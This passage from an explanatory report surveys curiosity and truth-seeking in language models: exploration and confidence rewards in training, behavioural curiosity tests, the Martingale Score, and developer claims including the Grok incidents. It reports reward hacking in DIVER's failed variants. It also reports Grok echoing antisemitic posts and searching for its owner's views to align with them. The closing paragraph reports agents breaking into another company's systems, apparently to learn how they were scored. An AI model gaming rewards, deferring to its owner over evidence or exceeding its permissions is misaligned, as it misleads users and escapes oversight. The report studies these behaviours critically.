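bonus = −(1 / T) × sum over t of log π(o<sub>t</sub> | q, o<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

Here q is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model assigned to token o<sub>t</sub> given the tokens before it. This quantity is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It is surprise in the sense used earlier, averaged over tokens, but measured on the model's own answer rather than on an observation of the world.

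Random characters would earn a very high bonus, much as television static does for an agent in a maze. Dai and colleagues therefore tie the bonus to the checker's reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min( |r| / κ, α × bonus )

The constant κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus, and ω usually shrinks during training. Suppose a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one −1, κ is 2, and α and ω are both 1. With bonuses of 0.1 and 0.4, a right answer scores 1.1 and 1.4, and a wrong one scores −0.9 and −0.6. Because of the cap, no wrong answer can score above −0.5. The model gets the most for being right in an unfamiliar way and loses the most for a confident mistake. Dai and colleagues prove that training shifts the model's probabilities in the same directions.

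They also noticed that, under plain GRPO, the model's confidence gradually stopped tracking whether its answers were correct. They call this calibration collapse, and the perplexity bonus reduced it. For truth-seeking, this reduction matters more than a small gain in accuracy, because users get some warning of errors when a model's confidence tracks its correctness.

A second version of the bonus works with algorithms that include a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will get. Dai and colleagues train several critics on different samples of the answers and reward the model where their estimates disagree. They prove that, in an idealised setting, this disagreement is a consistent estimate of a pseudo-count bonus. The approach resembles the method with several forward models, but the critics predict the reward from the checker instead of the next observation.

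The reported gain is about 3 percentage points on the AIME, an American school math competition with 30 problems a year, which means solving about one more of the 30.

### Counting with coin flips

MERCI, the method in *Count Counts*, makes counting workable by using a second copy of the language model with a small network attached. Each time the model reaches some point in a text, the program draws 20 random numbers, each either +1 or −1, and trains the small network to predict them from the text so far. Because the numbers are random, the network's best prediction for each number is the average of the values it has already seen for that text. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits the expected square is 1/n. The average square of the 20 outputs therefore estimates one divided by the count. The network also gives similar outputs for similar texts.

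The bonus for an answer combines these estimates:

bonus = √[ (1 / l) × sum over i of ‖f(s<sub>i</sub>)‖² / d ]

Here f(s<sub>i</sub>) is the network's output for the text up to token i, d is 20, and l is the length of the answer. The sum covers only tokens that pass three filters, which keep the highest-scoring tokens in each answer, drop isolated spikes, and remove bonuses for repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters that the model writes only to collect the bonus. A cap prevents the bonus from turning a below-average answer into an above-average one.

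Zhang and colleagues justify the method by observing that when a language model solves a mathematics problem without tools, each action just adds a token to the text, so the model has nothing to discover about what its actions will do. Unlike in the mazes, only the reward is uncertain. The method uses counts as a proxy for that uncertainty, and "exploration" means writing texts the model has not written before.

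MERCI raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on six benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2% under GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% under DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. With 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the GRPO model solved 15 without MERCI's bonus and 18 with it. On Spider, the bonus raised pass@16 from 82.9% to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the drop GRPO had caused.

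### Diversity and how models exploit it

The count bonus compares an answer with everything the model has written during training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compare it only with the other answers in its group. Their method, DIVER, has two measures of diversity:

textual diversity = average over the other answers of (1 − word overlap with that answer)

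equational diversity = formulas found in no other answer / all formulas in this answer

If a solution to the price problem contains four formulas and three of them appear in other solutions, its equational diversity is 0.25.

Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, while a different-looking solution is easy to produce. This invites reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Hu and colleagues tested this directly. When they rewarded diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, the answers became enormously long and accuracy on the tests fell badly. A penalty for length stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. The version that worked gives the bonus only to correct answers:

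total reward = correctness + λ × diversity, if the answer is correct

They also cap the diversity term and lower λ over time.

Hu and colleagues claim that potential-based shaping, described earlier, provides a further safeguard. They treat diversity as the rating of a text and prove that rewarding changes in the rating leaves the best policy unchanged. But by their own calculation, the changes add up over a whole answer to the diversity of the finished text, multiplied by a discount. Of two equally correct answers, the more unusual one can therefore earn a higher total. The shaping guarantee normally requires every ending to have the same rating, or a deduction at the last step like the one Forbes and colleagues use. Without either, the restriction to correct answers is what protects accuracy.

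The restriction seems to work well enough. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER averaged 42.3% on six mathematics benchmarks using textual diversity and 43.0% using equational diversity, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that already encourages exploration. Both forms of DIVER also beat this baseline on three tests outside mathematics, but there textual diversity did better, averaging 58.4% compared with 56.5% for equational diversity and 55.2% for the baseline.

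### Different ways to begin an answer

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, leave the language model itself unchanged. They train a set of prefixes, short lists of numbers that the program places in front of the question to steer the answer. One starts out as an instruction to write down equations and solve them exactly, another as an instruction to divide the problem into cases. A second program, a classifier, reads each answer and guesses which prefix produced it. The reward in their method, IMAX, is

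total reward = correctness + β × log q(z | x, y)

where q(z | x, y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true prefix z after reading question x and answer y. If the classifier is certain and right, the second term is zero. If it can only guess between two prefixes, the logarithm is −0.69, which costs 0.007 at the paper's weight of 0.01. The prefixes therefore gain a little by leading to recognisably different answers. Mathematically, this approximates the mutual information between prefix and answer, which is the quantity behind empowerment, with the choice of prefix as the action.

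Xu and colleagues found that the prefixes changed how the model solved problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the first prefix led to more algebra and the second to more case distinctions and checking. A trivial difference, such as starting every answer with the same odd word, could also have satisfied the classifier.

They also adapted the rewards from DIVER and MERCI to prefixes, so the methods can be compared on the same models. The table gives results on MATH-500 with four answers per question, for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

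| Reward | 4B, pass@4 | 4B, average accuracy | 8B, pass@4 | 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only (GRPO) | 57.60% | 43.45% | 66.40% | 40.20% |
| With DIVER's diversity | 57.80% | 31.75% | 63.00% | 36.65% |
| With MERCI's counts | 60.80% | 30.75% | 66.40% | 37.95% |
| With IMAX | 69.20% | 50.45% | 67.20% | 41.00% |

IMAX's large gain on the smaller model almost disappeared on the larger one. IMAX also lowered average accuracy on some other benchmarks, such as Minerva, where the smaller model fell from 13.33% to 11.86%. The paper's abstract claims gains of up to 10.57 points in average accuracy, but the largest improvement in its main table over the same algorithm without IMAX is 8.1 points.

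The two older bonuses led to lower average accuracy than no bonus. The test was unfair to both, because their inventors designed them for training a whole model and Xu and colleagues kept the default weights. Still, the result resembles that of the Atari comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues, where bonuses that had done well in their inventors' own experiments often failed to beat simple random exploration.

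An exploration bonus may not make a model's answers more diverse. Yang and colleagues compared Guided-RLVR with two other bonuses on 500 mathematics problems. The other two, one rewarding entropy and one rewarding differences in the model's internal representations, both led to less diverse answers than plain GRPO. Guided-RLVR, which raises the probability of words such as "However" at the start of uncertain sentences, led to more diverse answers than plain GRPO.

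### Rewards for confidence

Every method so far needs a checker, and for many questions nobody has an answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, survey rewards that do without one. Some measure how confident the model was while writing, for example with

reward = (1 / T) × sum over t of log π(o<sub>t</sub> | q, o<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

which is exactly the bonus from CDE with its sign reversed. Others use majority voting and give 1 to each answer that agrees with the most common result in its group. These rewards are intrinsic in the sense that the program computes them from the model's own output, but they discourage exploration. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) points out the contrast itself: exploration methods mostly increase entropy, while its own method lowers it and still improves reasoning.

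Majority voting can reward a wrong answer, as it does in the price problem. Five of the eight answers were that the price was unchanged, so these five get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each "unchanged" answer therefore has an advantage of 0.77, and each of the two right answers has an advantage of −1.29, so training makes the right answer less likely.

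Suppose each round of training doubles the odds in favour of "unchanged", which start at 5 to 3. After four rounds the odds are 80 to 3, and the model gives this wrong answer 96% of the time. The right answer's share has fallen from 25% to 2.4%, assuming it still makes up two-thirds of the answers other than "unchanged". The model now appears very confident, and its answers agree almost perfectly. Adding a checker at this point would help only slowly, because it can't reinforce an answer that the model doesn't write, and the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one right answer has fallen from 90% to 18%.

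*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes this loop in real training. One model learned from true answers, another from majority votes, and a third from majority votes with the wrong ones removed. The model trained on all the majority votes improved at first and then quickly got worse, and the votes became less accurate before the sharp decline. Removing the wrong votes made training stable, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse.

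He et al. found the same rise and fall with every confidence or voting reward they tried. They attribute it to sharpening, meaning that all these rewards amplify the preferences the model already has. Sharpening improves the model's answers if it is usually most confident when it is right, and otherwise entrenches its errors. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on technical settings. Training on small, specialised sets of questions caused no collapse, even when all the initial preferences were wrong.

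*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without an answer key by rewarding the answers that would change the model least if it trained on them. The reward had to be corrected for length, because otherwise the answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. With the correction, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 67.1% after training with the answer key and 66.5% with INTUITOR, an earlier reward based on confidence.

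These gains are real, but a reward that contains no information about the right answers can't have taught them to the model. More probably, training brought out an ability that the model already had but used unreliably. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that such rewards are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. A model that has read a great deal of school mathematics probably meets both conditions on that material, but it may meet neither on an unsolved scientific question.

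Training with intrinsic rewards can also worsen a model's performance on other tasks. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, INTUITOR lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 36.9% to 24.5%, while training with the answer key raised it slightly. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that confidence rewards push a model towards formulaic text in writing tasks.

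Some systems reward both confidence and something closer to curiosity. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions EVOL-RL, which combines majority voting with a preference for responses with unusual meanings, to prevent collapse. In R-Zero, which He and colleagues describe, one model sets problems for another and gets the most reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. This is a sensible way to find problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. But the solver's reward comes from a majority vote, which is probably less reliable on these problems than on ones where nearly all the answers agree.

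### What the checker supplies

In the experiments with CDE, MERCI, DIVER and IMAX, the training signal about correctness comes from the checker. The bonus affects which answers the model writes, and so how often there are correct answers to reinforce. In DIVER's failed variants, where the checker did not restrain the pursuit of novelty, the same model trained on the same problems learned to write long, varied and wrong answers.

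The checker is also limited because it usually compares only the final result with the answer key. An unusual but invalid derivation that ends in the right number therefore gets full marks, and a diversity bonus raises its reward further, since few other answers will contain the same mistake. Over many problems, bad reasoning should fail more often than good reasoning, but each lucky success still reinforces the bad reasoning a little.

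Information about the goal can also direct the search better than novelty does. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding good answers to 500 health questions, with the same number of attempts for each. Branching off wherever the model was uncertain about the next token did worse than random sampling. The best method had the model try again after seeing its failed answer and the grading criteria that answer had not met, information the other two methods did not provide. The grader was a language model applying a checklist, so the result shows that the model got better at satisfying this grader. How true its answers were depended on the checklist and the grader's judgement.

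Ordinary text can be used to check a model's reasoning when no one has written an answer key. In RLP, a method described by He and colleagues, a model writes some reasoning before predicting the next part of a document. Its reward is how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The document is independent of the model, so the model can't raise its score merely by agreeing with itself. But the reward is for predicting what an author wrote, so if most documents on a subject repeat the same error, reasoning that leads to the error will score well.

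### Looking things up and testing theories

A few systems use curiosity to get facts from outside the model. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built one for an agent that operates a smartphone. Before each action, a language model predicts a description of the next screen, and afterwards it describes the screen that appeared. The curiosity score is the divergence between the two sets of word probabilities, plus an allowance for words too improbable to list. When the sum of an app's scores passes a threshold, the system searches manuals, source code and records of earlier runs, and writes the agent a short guide to the app.

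A wrong prediction leads the system to consult a document, which makes this the closest example in this section to the historian asking for a ledger. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the guides raised the success rate by an average of six percentage points, and the best combination of models reached 88.8%. The allowance for improbable words stays above zero when the prediction matches the screen perfectly, so an app with constantly changing content, such as a news feed, could trigger searches even if the agent fully understands how the app works. The benchmark measures completed tasks and doesn't check the guides for errors.

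*WorldLLM* (2025) has a language model form theories about its environment. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the system combines curiosity-driven exploration with Bayesian inference, repeatedly proposing readable hypotheses and testing them. The tests use evidence from the environment instead of an answer key, whereas a reward for confidence involves no such test. This evidence can't distinguish between theories that agree on everything observed so far, but exploration helps by looking for cases where a current theory predicts badly.

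### Choosing scientific hypotheses by surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) applies a similar idea to scientific data. The system proposes hypotheses about a dataset and runs an analysis to test each one. Its reward is how much the results change a language model's beliefs, which is called Bayesian surprise or information gain. It then searches for more hypotheses along the lines of inquiry that have earned the most reward.

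In a human study, two-thirds of the discoveries that the system rated as surprising also surprised people. This supports using a language model in place of a human reader to judge surprise, but a surprising finding can still be false.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that the system scored each new hypothesis against the language model's original beliefs, ignoring what earlier tests had shown. Experts judged that 29.54% of the supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience, and 25% in social science, followed from earlier discoveries. The improved system updates the language model's beliefs as evidence comes in and looks for more varied hypotheses. Across five fields, it accumulated 30.62% more surprise on average, measured against the updated beliefs. The experts' judgements show that the original system was repeating itself, but they don't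 establish that either system's findings were true.

A search for surprise tends to collect flukes. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and its analysis detects 80% of true effects but also reports an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. It will report about 8 true discoveries and 50 false ones. An ideal Bayesian observer would therefore raise the probability of each reported effect from 1% to only about 14%. A language model that accepted each result at face value might raise it to 95%, and would record far more surprise. A reward for surprise would then be highest where the model most overestimated the evidence. Repeating each test on data that the system had not searched would expose most of these flukes.

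## Tests and records of language models in use

Once training ends, a language model receives no more reward and its parameters stay fixed, so a training bonus can affect it only through the behaviour it learned. Researchers who call such a model curious therefore usually mean that it asks questions, looks things up or tries new options. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) state in *What Makes a Question Curious?* that they use the word for observable behaviour and do not attribute a psychological state to the model. Researchers can also test part of truth-seeking from a model's outputs, by recording the beliefs it states before and after it reasons about a question.

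### Asking a model whether it is curious

The simplest way to test a language model for curiosity is to ask it about itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, gave nine models a curiosity questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Each model rated how well 24 statements described it, on a scale from 1 to 7. People average 5.03 on "joyous exploration", the enjoyment of new experiences and knowledge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 6.58, and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 7.00, the highest possible score. On coping with the stress that new things can cause, every model rated itself below the human average of 5.36, with scores between 3.45 and 4.40.

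These answers are weak evidence, because a model trained on many descriptions of curious people can easily produce a similar description of itself. Wang and colleagues also checked whether each model's answers to related statements were consistent, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect consistency. People scored above 0.8 on all six parts of the questionnaire, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model is curious. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1 on joyous exploration, where it apparently gave every statement a 7.

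Wang and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. In one game, players had to complete a word with missing letters, such as "E_ _E_TI_N", and could then ask to see the answer. The models asked in 70% to 80% of cases, and humans in 37.8%. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that language models have a stronger thirst for knowledge than people.

The result is hard to interpret. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model gives up part of its reward to look, while another mentions no penalty. If there is no penalty, saying yes shows very little, and even a stated penalty may not matter to a model that has no use for points. An assistant trained to be agreeable might accept the offer just because someone made it. The model also usually can't use the word later, as a person could, because it loses the word when the conversation ends.

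In a second game, the model sat in an imaginary submarine with two windows. The first would show one of three kinds of fish, and the second one of six. All the models were less inclined than people to choose the second window, and InternLM hardly ever did. If the fish are random and equally likely, the first window gives 1.58 bits of surprise and the second 2.58 bits. But the player already knows which kinds can appear, so it learns nothing about how the sea works from either window. An agent that seeks information gain would therefore have no reason to prefer one over the other, and the game measures something closer to a preference for surprise.

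### Exploring an unfamiliar game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used *Little Alchemy 2*, a game that rewards exploration. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, or about one in 75, so players do much better by thinking about what the elements mean than by guessing at random.

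Human players found 42 elements on average in 500 tries. With the same number of tries, GPT-4o found 35, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9. The exception was o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, which found 177.

To learn why, Pan and colleagues looked at which elements each player chose and compared the choices with two scores. The first measures how little the player has used an element:

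uncertainty = √( log T / (t + 1) )

T is the number of tries so far and t is how often the player has chosen that element. After 100 tries, an element the player has never used scores 2.15 and one used eight times scores 0.72, so the score is close to a count bonus. The second score, which Pan and colleagues call empowerment, estimates how many further elements an element will lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. This definition is looser than the one given earlier but, like that one, favours actions that give the player more influence later.

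People used both scores. GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly chose elements they had used less and gave almost no weight to what an element might lead to, while o1 gave both scores more weight than people did. When Pan and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, the models tried more new combinations, but most of these produced nothing. Random exploration fails here, as it does in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because successes are too rare to find by accident.

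The paper's title comes from an analysis of the larger Llama model, which processes its input in a series of layers. Signals related to uncertainty were strongest in layer 2, and those that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. Signals related to empowerment were strongest in layer 72. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model's choice is settled before it computes what an element might lead to. When they switched off the signal most closely related to empowerment, the model's choices depended even less on empowerment, which is good evidence that the signal matters. The evidence for the claim about timing is weaker, because the model's output comes from the last layer, and a signal in an early layer can predict the choice without determining it.

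A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use the results of late layers when it produces its next words, which may explain part of o1's lead. The game's recipes are also easy to find online, so o1 may have memorized some of them. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would play.

### Finding something and not using it

An agent can get a poor result because it never found the good options or because it didn't use the ones it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures these two failures separately in eleven models. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than a program that acted at random. In one setting, Mistral Large fell short of the best possible result by 0.33, of which 0.07 came from poor exploration and 0.26 from poor use of what it had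 found.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Cohere, describes a related failure in which agents come across highly relevant but unexpected information and don't take it into account. The historian in the county library would do the same if she opened the insurer's ledger while looking for something else, saw the payment for the fire in 1810, and went on searching for a document that mentions 1790. She would still score well on the number of books opened, so a test that counts only what an agent has visited can't detect this failure.

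### Asking when something is missing

Asking is often the easiest way for a model in a conversation to get information. To do so, it has to notice that something is missing and then find a question that would elicit it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests these abilities separately. In one part, the model sees a problem without any dialogue and has to identify how much information is missing. A failure here comes from how the model assesses the problem, not from how it handles a conversation.

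Another part uses the game Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. The best questions split the remaining objects evenly, as the ideal knowledge-seeking agent splits its hypotheses. With sixteen equally likely objects left, asking whether the object is a rabbit yields only 0.34 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits them evenly.

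Borah and colleagues used a language model to sort assistants' questions by purpose in four public collections of conversations. The assistant was a language model in three of the collections, and people wrote its replies in the fourth. A question counted as curious if it asked about reasons, evidence, assumptions, alternatives or other points of view, so "What assumptions are you making?" counted but "Would you like me to continue?" did not. Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curious, depending on the collection. Human annotators agreed with the model about whether a question was curious 92% of the time.

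Their definition excludes questions such as "What do you mean by X?", which they class as clarification. Such a question is knowledge-seeking as this report uses the term, because the assistant needs the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the task. The 17% to 28% range therefore probably understates how often assistants ask questions because they lack information. A question about the user's assumptions, however, may help the user more than the assistant.

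Curious questions were most common after users had written about research, arguments or studying. Borah and colleagues matched each curious question with an ordinary one from a similar conversation and compared the users' next messages. Messages that followed a curious question were more often curious themselves, by 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points in the three collections with real models but only 1.5 points in the one with human-written replies. They don't claim that the questions caused the difference, and users who are already curious may prompt such questions. The conversations also come from older models, such as GPT-4 and the first Llama-based chatbots.

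### Whether reasoning moves a belief in a predictable direction

These tests show whether a model gets information, but not whether it treats that information fairly. One way to check uses the fact that an agent following Bayes' rule can never predict which way its own belief will move on average.

Suppose a model estimates, before reasoning, that a bill has a 60% chance of passing, and reasoning might then move the estimate to 80% or to 40%. If the two are equally likely, the average estimate after reasoning is still 60%. But if the estimate ends at 80% three times out of four, the average is 70%. Anyone who knows this can predict a rise, so the model's initial estimate should have been 70%. For the coin from the drawer, one toss moves the probability of the heads-heavy kind from 50% to either 75% or 25%, each equally likely, so the average stays at 50%. Mathematicians call a quantity a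 martingale if its expected future value always equals its current value.

A single rise from 60% to 80% proves nothing, because the model may have thought of a good argument. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore look at many questions together and fit a straight line to the results:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, then on average a model that starts at 60% moves to 61%, one that starts at 90% moves to 94%, and one that starts at 10% moves to 6%. The model drifts towards the side it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, M is zero on average.

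They tested six models on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. The rest asked whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o read each step and estimated how strongly the tested model believed the claim at that point. The table gives the scores for models that received no special instructions.

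| Model | Forecasts | r/ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these scores are positive, and all except GPT-4o's score for forecasts differ significantly from zero. He and colleagues repeated the test with instructions either to think critically or to stick to the first view. Of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction, 51 gave a positive score. The three exceptions were all in paper reviews under the instruction to stick to the first view, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

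The scores apply to a single step of reasoning, so even small ones could add up over several steps. If the drift continued at the same rate for ten steps, with 50% as the neutral point, a belief of 60% would rise without any new outside evidence to 64% at the average score for forecasts (0.037) and to 77% at the average score for r/ChangeMyView (0.103).

Telling a model to think critically hardly helped. The average score across all set-ups was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides had mixed results. In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, so there was no clear drift. In debates about paper reviews, all 18 were positive.

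### Whether the drift makes a model less accurate

A model's M score can be positive even when reasoning improves its forecasts. For example, a model might habitually forecast 60% when its arguments support 80%, and then reach 80% by thinking the arguments through. He and his colleagues therefore compared the M scores with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

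On the forecasting questions, set-ups with more drift had worse Brier scores. According to the fitted line, a set-up with no drift would do slightly better than always answering 50%, and one with a Martingale Score of 0.04 would do worse than that baseline. This counts against the harmless explanation, though these models were poor forecasters at best. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a link between drift and accuracy for paper reviews, perhaps because conferences' decisions are themselves inconsistent.

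He et al. overstate their result when they claim to have demonstrated causality. They compared set-ups while controlling for model, instruction and question type, which rules out some other explanations. But they did not test whether accuracy improved when they reduced the drift without changing anything else.

The Martingale Score alone also can't identify a truth-seeking model. A model that never changes its mind scores zero, which looks ideal. A model that raises every belief by five percentage points also scores zero, because the constant in the formula absorbs the change. The historian who reads the ledger and stays sure of 1790 would pass. To detect her failure, a test has to supply evidence of known strength and measure whether the belief moves far enough. He and colleagues studied only what models do with their own reasoning and left new outside evidence to later work.

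Errors in measuring the starting belief are less of a problem for the main finding. If GPT-4o happened to rate a first step too high, its next rating would tend to be lower, which would reduce M. The true drift may therefore be somewhat larger than the measured drift. Two human evaluators' ratings also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but each rated only about twenty problems.

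### Curiosity and accuracy in the same models

None of these studies measures both curiosity and truth-seeking in the same models. The second half of Wang and colleagues' paper comes closest, testing whether models answer more accurately when they reason by asking themselves questions. They told GPT-4o-mini that it was "a smart and curious student" and encouraged it to ask "why" and "what if". Its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.2% on a test of finding hidden clues in a text, and from 63.7% to 65.8% in mathematics.

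Training produced larger gains. Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.6% of the mathematics problems after training on ordinary step-by-step solutions, and 64.8% after training on solutions rewritten as questions and answers. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, rewrote those solutions, so the smaller model may have benefited from better explanations as well as from the questions. The model also answered the questions itself, so they added no outside facts. These results compare ways of prompting and training, so they don't show that the models that asked to see more answers in the word game were more accurate.

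*CuriousTogether* (2026) puts several language models in a group, tells one or all of them to be curious, and has them answer questions together. Its instructions would make any effect on accuracy hard to attribute to curiosity. The prompt that begins "You are a curious agent" calls for the best answer "based on common sense", and a later prompt instructs the models to dismiss rare edge cases and technicalities, which a curious agent would normally examine closely.

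GPT-4o took part in three of the experiments above, so its results can be roughly compared. It was among the models that chose to see the answers to word puzzles more often than people did, but it found fewer elements than people in *Little Alchemy 2*. Its reasoning showed almost no drift on forecasts but clear drift on questions of value. In this model, then, apparent curiosity about answers did not go with good exploration, and how evenly it revised its beliefs depended on the subject. One model's results in three unrelated tests can't show how curiosity and truth-seeking are related in general.

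A proper test would let a model choose which evidence to look up and then measure how it revised its belief. He et al. suggest adding a search for evidence to their test, but note that the search must not reveal the outcome the model is supposed to forecast.

### What developers say they want

In their published aims, developers treat truth-seeking as something to train for and mostly separate it from curiosity. Anthropic's constitution, published in its current form in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It lists truth-seeking among Claude's values and covers honesty separately, at greater length. Claude is meant to follow the evidence where it leads and to examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones, which is close to what the Martingale Score is designed to measure.

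OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a chapter called "Seek the truth together", under which models should be accurate, express uncertainty and not flatter users. The Model Spec also tells models not to adopt additional goals as ends in themselves. An OpenAI model that followed this instruction would gather information to do its task, whereas Musk argues for an AI that wants to understand the universe for its own sake.

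Developers' stated aims for a model don't show that training achieved them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too eager to agree with users.

xAI makes the strongest claim. In July 2025, the account of its chatbot Grok on X, Musk's social network, posted that "xAI is training only truth-seeking", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The sentence appeared in a message announcing that the company was removing antisemitic posts that Grok had written.

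### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames, praised Adolf Hitler and spread antisemitic stereotypes, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later and published an explanation. According to the timeline quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July the company changed software that feeds text to Grok, and it noticed unwanted responses the next morning. The change was live for 16 hours.

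The change had brought back a set of outdated instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* explains that one of them led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. The Hill quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI removed the outdated instructions, rebuilt the system and said it would publish the new instructions.

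xAI's explanation is plausible, since a language model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions it reads before each conversation. If it is right, the episode doesn't show that xAI had trained Grok to hold antisemitic beliefs. It does show how little protection the training gave. A few lines of text were enough to make Grok repeat what the people around it were saying, whatever the facts. A person who cared about the truth could imitate someone's tone without adopting their claims, and a model would need a similar ability for its developers to call it truth-seeking with much confidence. The account is also xAI's own, and the company had an interest in blaming a temporary instruction instead of the model it sells.

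This was xAI's second such explanation in two months. After an update on 14 May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published on US Senator John Hickenlooper's website. xAI attributed the May episode to an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions. The letter asks which checks xAI had introduced, whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI released the updates.

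### Looking up the owner's opinion

Another problem became public in the same week, when xAI released Grok 4. Users noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its view on controversial subjects. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no direction to do this in Grok's instructions and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

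xAI gave a similar account. It said that Grok, when asked what it thinks, reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it could look for what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with the company. xAI then changed the instructions to require answers based on independent analysis.

In this case, Grok did look for information, and Musk's posts reduced its uncertainty about what Musk thinks. But they are poor evidence about who is right in a war. A test that counts how often a model searches before answering would have given Grok credit for the search. Assessing truth-seeking also requires checking which question the search was meant to answer.

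Both incidents are individual failures that drew attention because they were striking. They can't show how often Grok gets ordinary facts wrong, or whether it does so more often than other chatbots. That comparison would require asking several chatbots the same questions. The incidents do contradict the claim that xAI was training "only" truth-seeking, unless the claim was just a statement of intent.

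### Information-seeking beyond permission

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a program was scoring them. The agents sought information they did not have permission to seek, but this is not evidence of an intrinsic drive, because knowing how the scoring worked could help them get a better score.
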